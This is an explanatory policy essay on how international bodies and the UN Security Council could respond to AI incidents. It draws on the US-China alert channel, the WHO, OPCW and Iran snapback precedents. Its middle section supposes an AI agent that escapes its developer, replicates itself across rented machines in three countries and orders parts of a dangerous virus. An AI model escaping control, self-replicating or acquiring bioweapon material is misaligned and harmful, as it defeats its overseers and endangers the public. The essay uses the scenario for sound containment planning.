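The closest thing to an operational duty is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in September. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. The channel could spread a warning quickly, but neither government has to act on one. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff it or what counted as an incident (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

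Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require companies to report serious incidents to them, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The nuclear field has a precedent. Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention that sets out when a country must notify others of a radiation release and what it must tell them.

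### An emergency with one hour to act

Suppose an AI agent escapes from its developer and copies itself onto rented computers in the United States, China and Ireland. The number of copies doubles every 15 minutes. The agent has also ordered parts of a dangerous virus from a supplier in Singapore, and a courier will collect them in an hour. Three international bodies run the guardian's systems.

| Minute | Copies if nobody stops them | What has to happen | Who could do it |
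|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Somebody detects the agent. | the response body |
| 10 | about 160 | Somebody lists the other machines running it. | the compute body, if it may share rental records |
| 20 | about 250 | The supplier holds the DNA order. | the biosecurity body, once it has the account name |
| 30 | 400 | All three countries disconnect the machines. | the response body, if all three governments have consented |
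| 60 | 1,600 | The courier must leave without the DNA. | the supplier, if the hold is still in force |

If each body does its part in time in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, all three succeed in about 73%. If three governments also have to agree on the day, each with the same independent chance of doing so in time, the figure falls to 0.9^6, or about 53%. If the response body disconnects 360 of the 400 machines but one country refuses to let it disconnect the other 40, the agent can be back on 400 machines in about 50 minutes.

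None of the three directors could order the other two to act. The UN secretary-general can bring a threat to the Security Council's attention but cannot command independent agencies. Each government could give orders to companies on its own territory, which would probably be fastest if someone had already decided who gives the orders. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes at least nine American offices that help govern advanced AI, none of which is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or talks with other countries about reducing risk. It describes a similar problem in China.

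The World Health Organization is a partial model. Its director-general can declare an international health emergency without a vote of the member states, but the resulting recommendations are not binding. A guardian treaty could give each body's duty officer a similar power to declare an emergency, but with a few binding effects agreed in advance. The compute body would release only a list of machines, the biosecurity body would hold the named orders for a day, and the response body could disconnect the listed machines for up to six hours. In the consent design described earlier, a reviewer would still have to agree to the disconnection, and a fourth body could run the reviewer.

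### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council is the only existing institution that could lawfully order governments to support all three bodies. Its binding decisions take precedence over UN members' other treaties. After the Gulf War, it used a single resolution to create UNSCOM and give the IAEA new powers in Iraq. It could likewise widen a guardian's mandate much faster than a treaty conference could. If the Council agreed to combine the systems, three separate treaties would do little to prevent it.

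But the UN Security Council rarely agrees, partly because any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. A country has to abstain from some votes on settling a dispute it is involved in, but not from votes on enforcement. In the example, the United States and China could each veto an order to disconnect machines on their own territory, which would obstruct a rescue. The veto would also obstruct an attempt to turn the three systems into one guardian, at least when a permanent member objected.

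Even without a veto, an hour is very little time for the Council to reach a decision. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it began in 1990, but ambassadors usually need instructions from their capitals before they vote on anything binding. The Council would be more useful approving the rules before an emergency and deciding afterwards whether to extend a disconnection beyond six hours.

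Some international agreements let an action go ahead unless a vote stops it. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No member has demanded one. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could help restore them but not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. The sanctions returned, but Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

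A similar rule could let the guardian's six-hour measures begin at once unless the Council acted to stop them. It would be much harder to adopt than the rule on Iran, because the permanent members would have to accept limits on computers in their own countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit in November that the United States and China had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. That agreement leaves each government in command of its own systems. Letting an international duty officer disconnect American machines would be a much larger concession, and the Inquirer quotes an American representative as saying that the United States will not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian governments.
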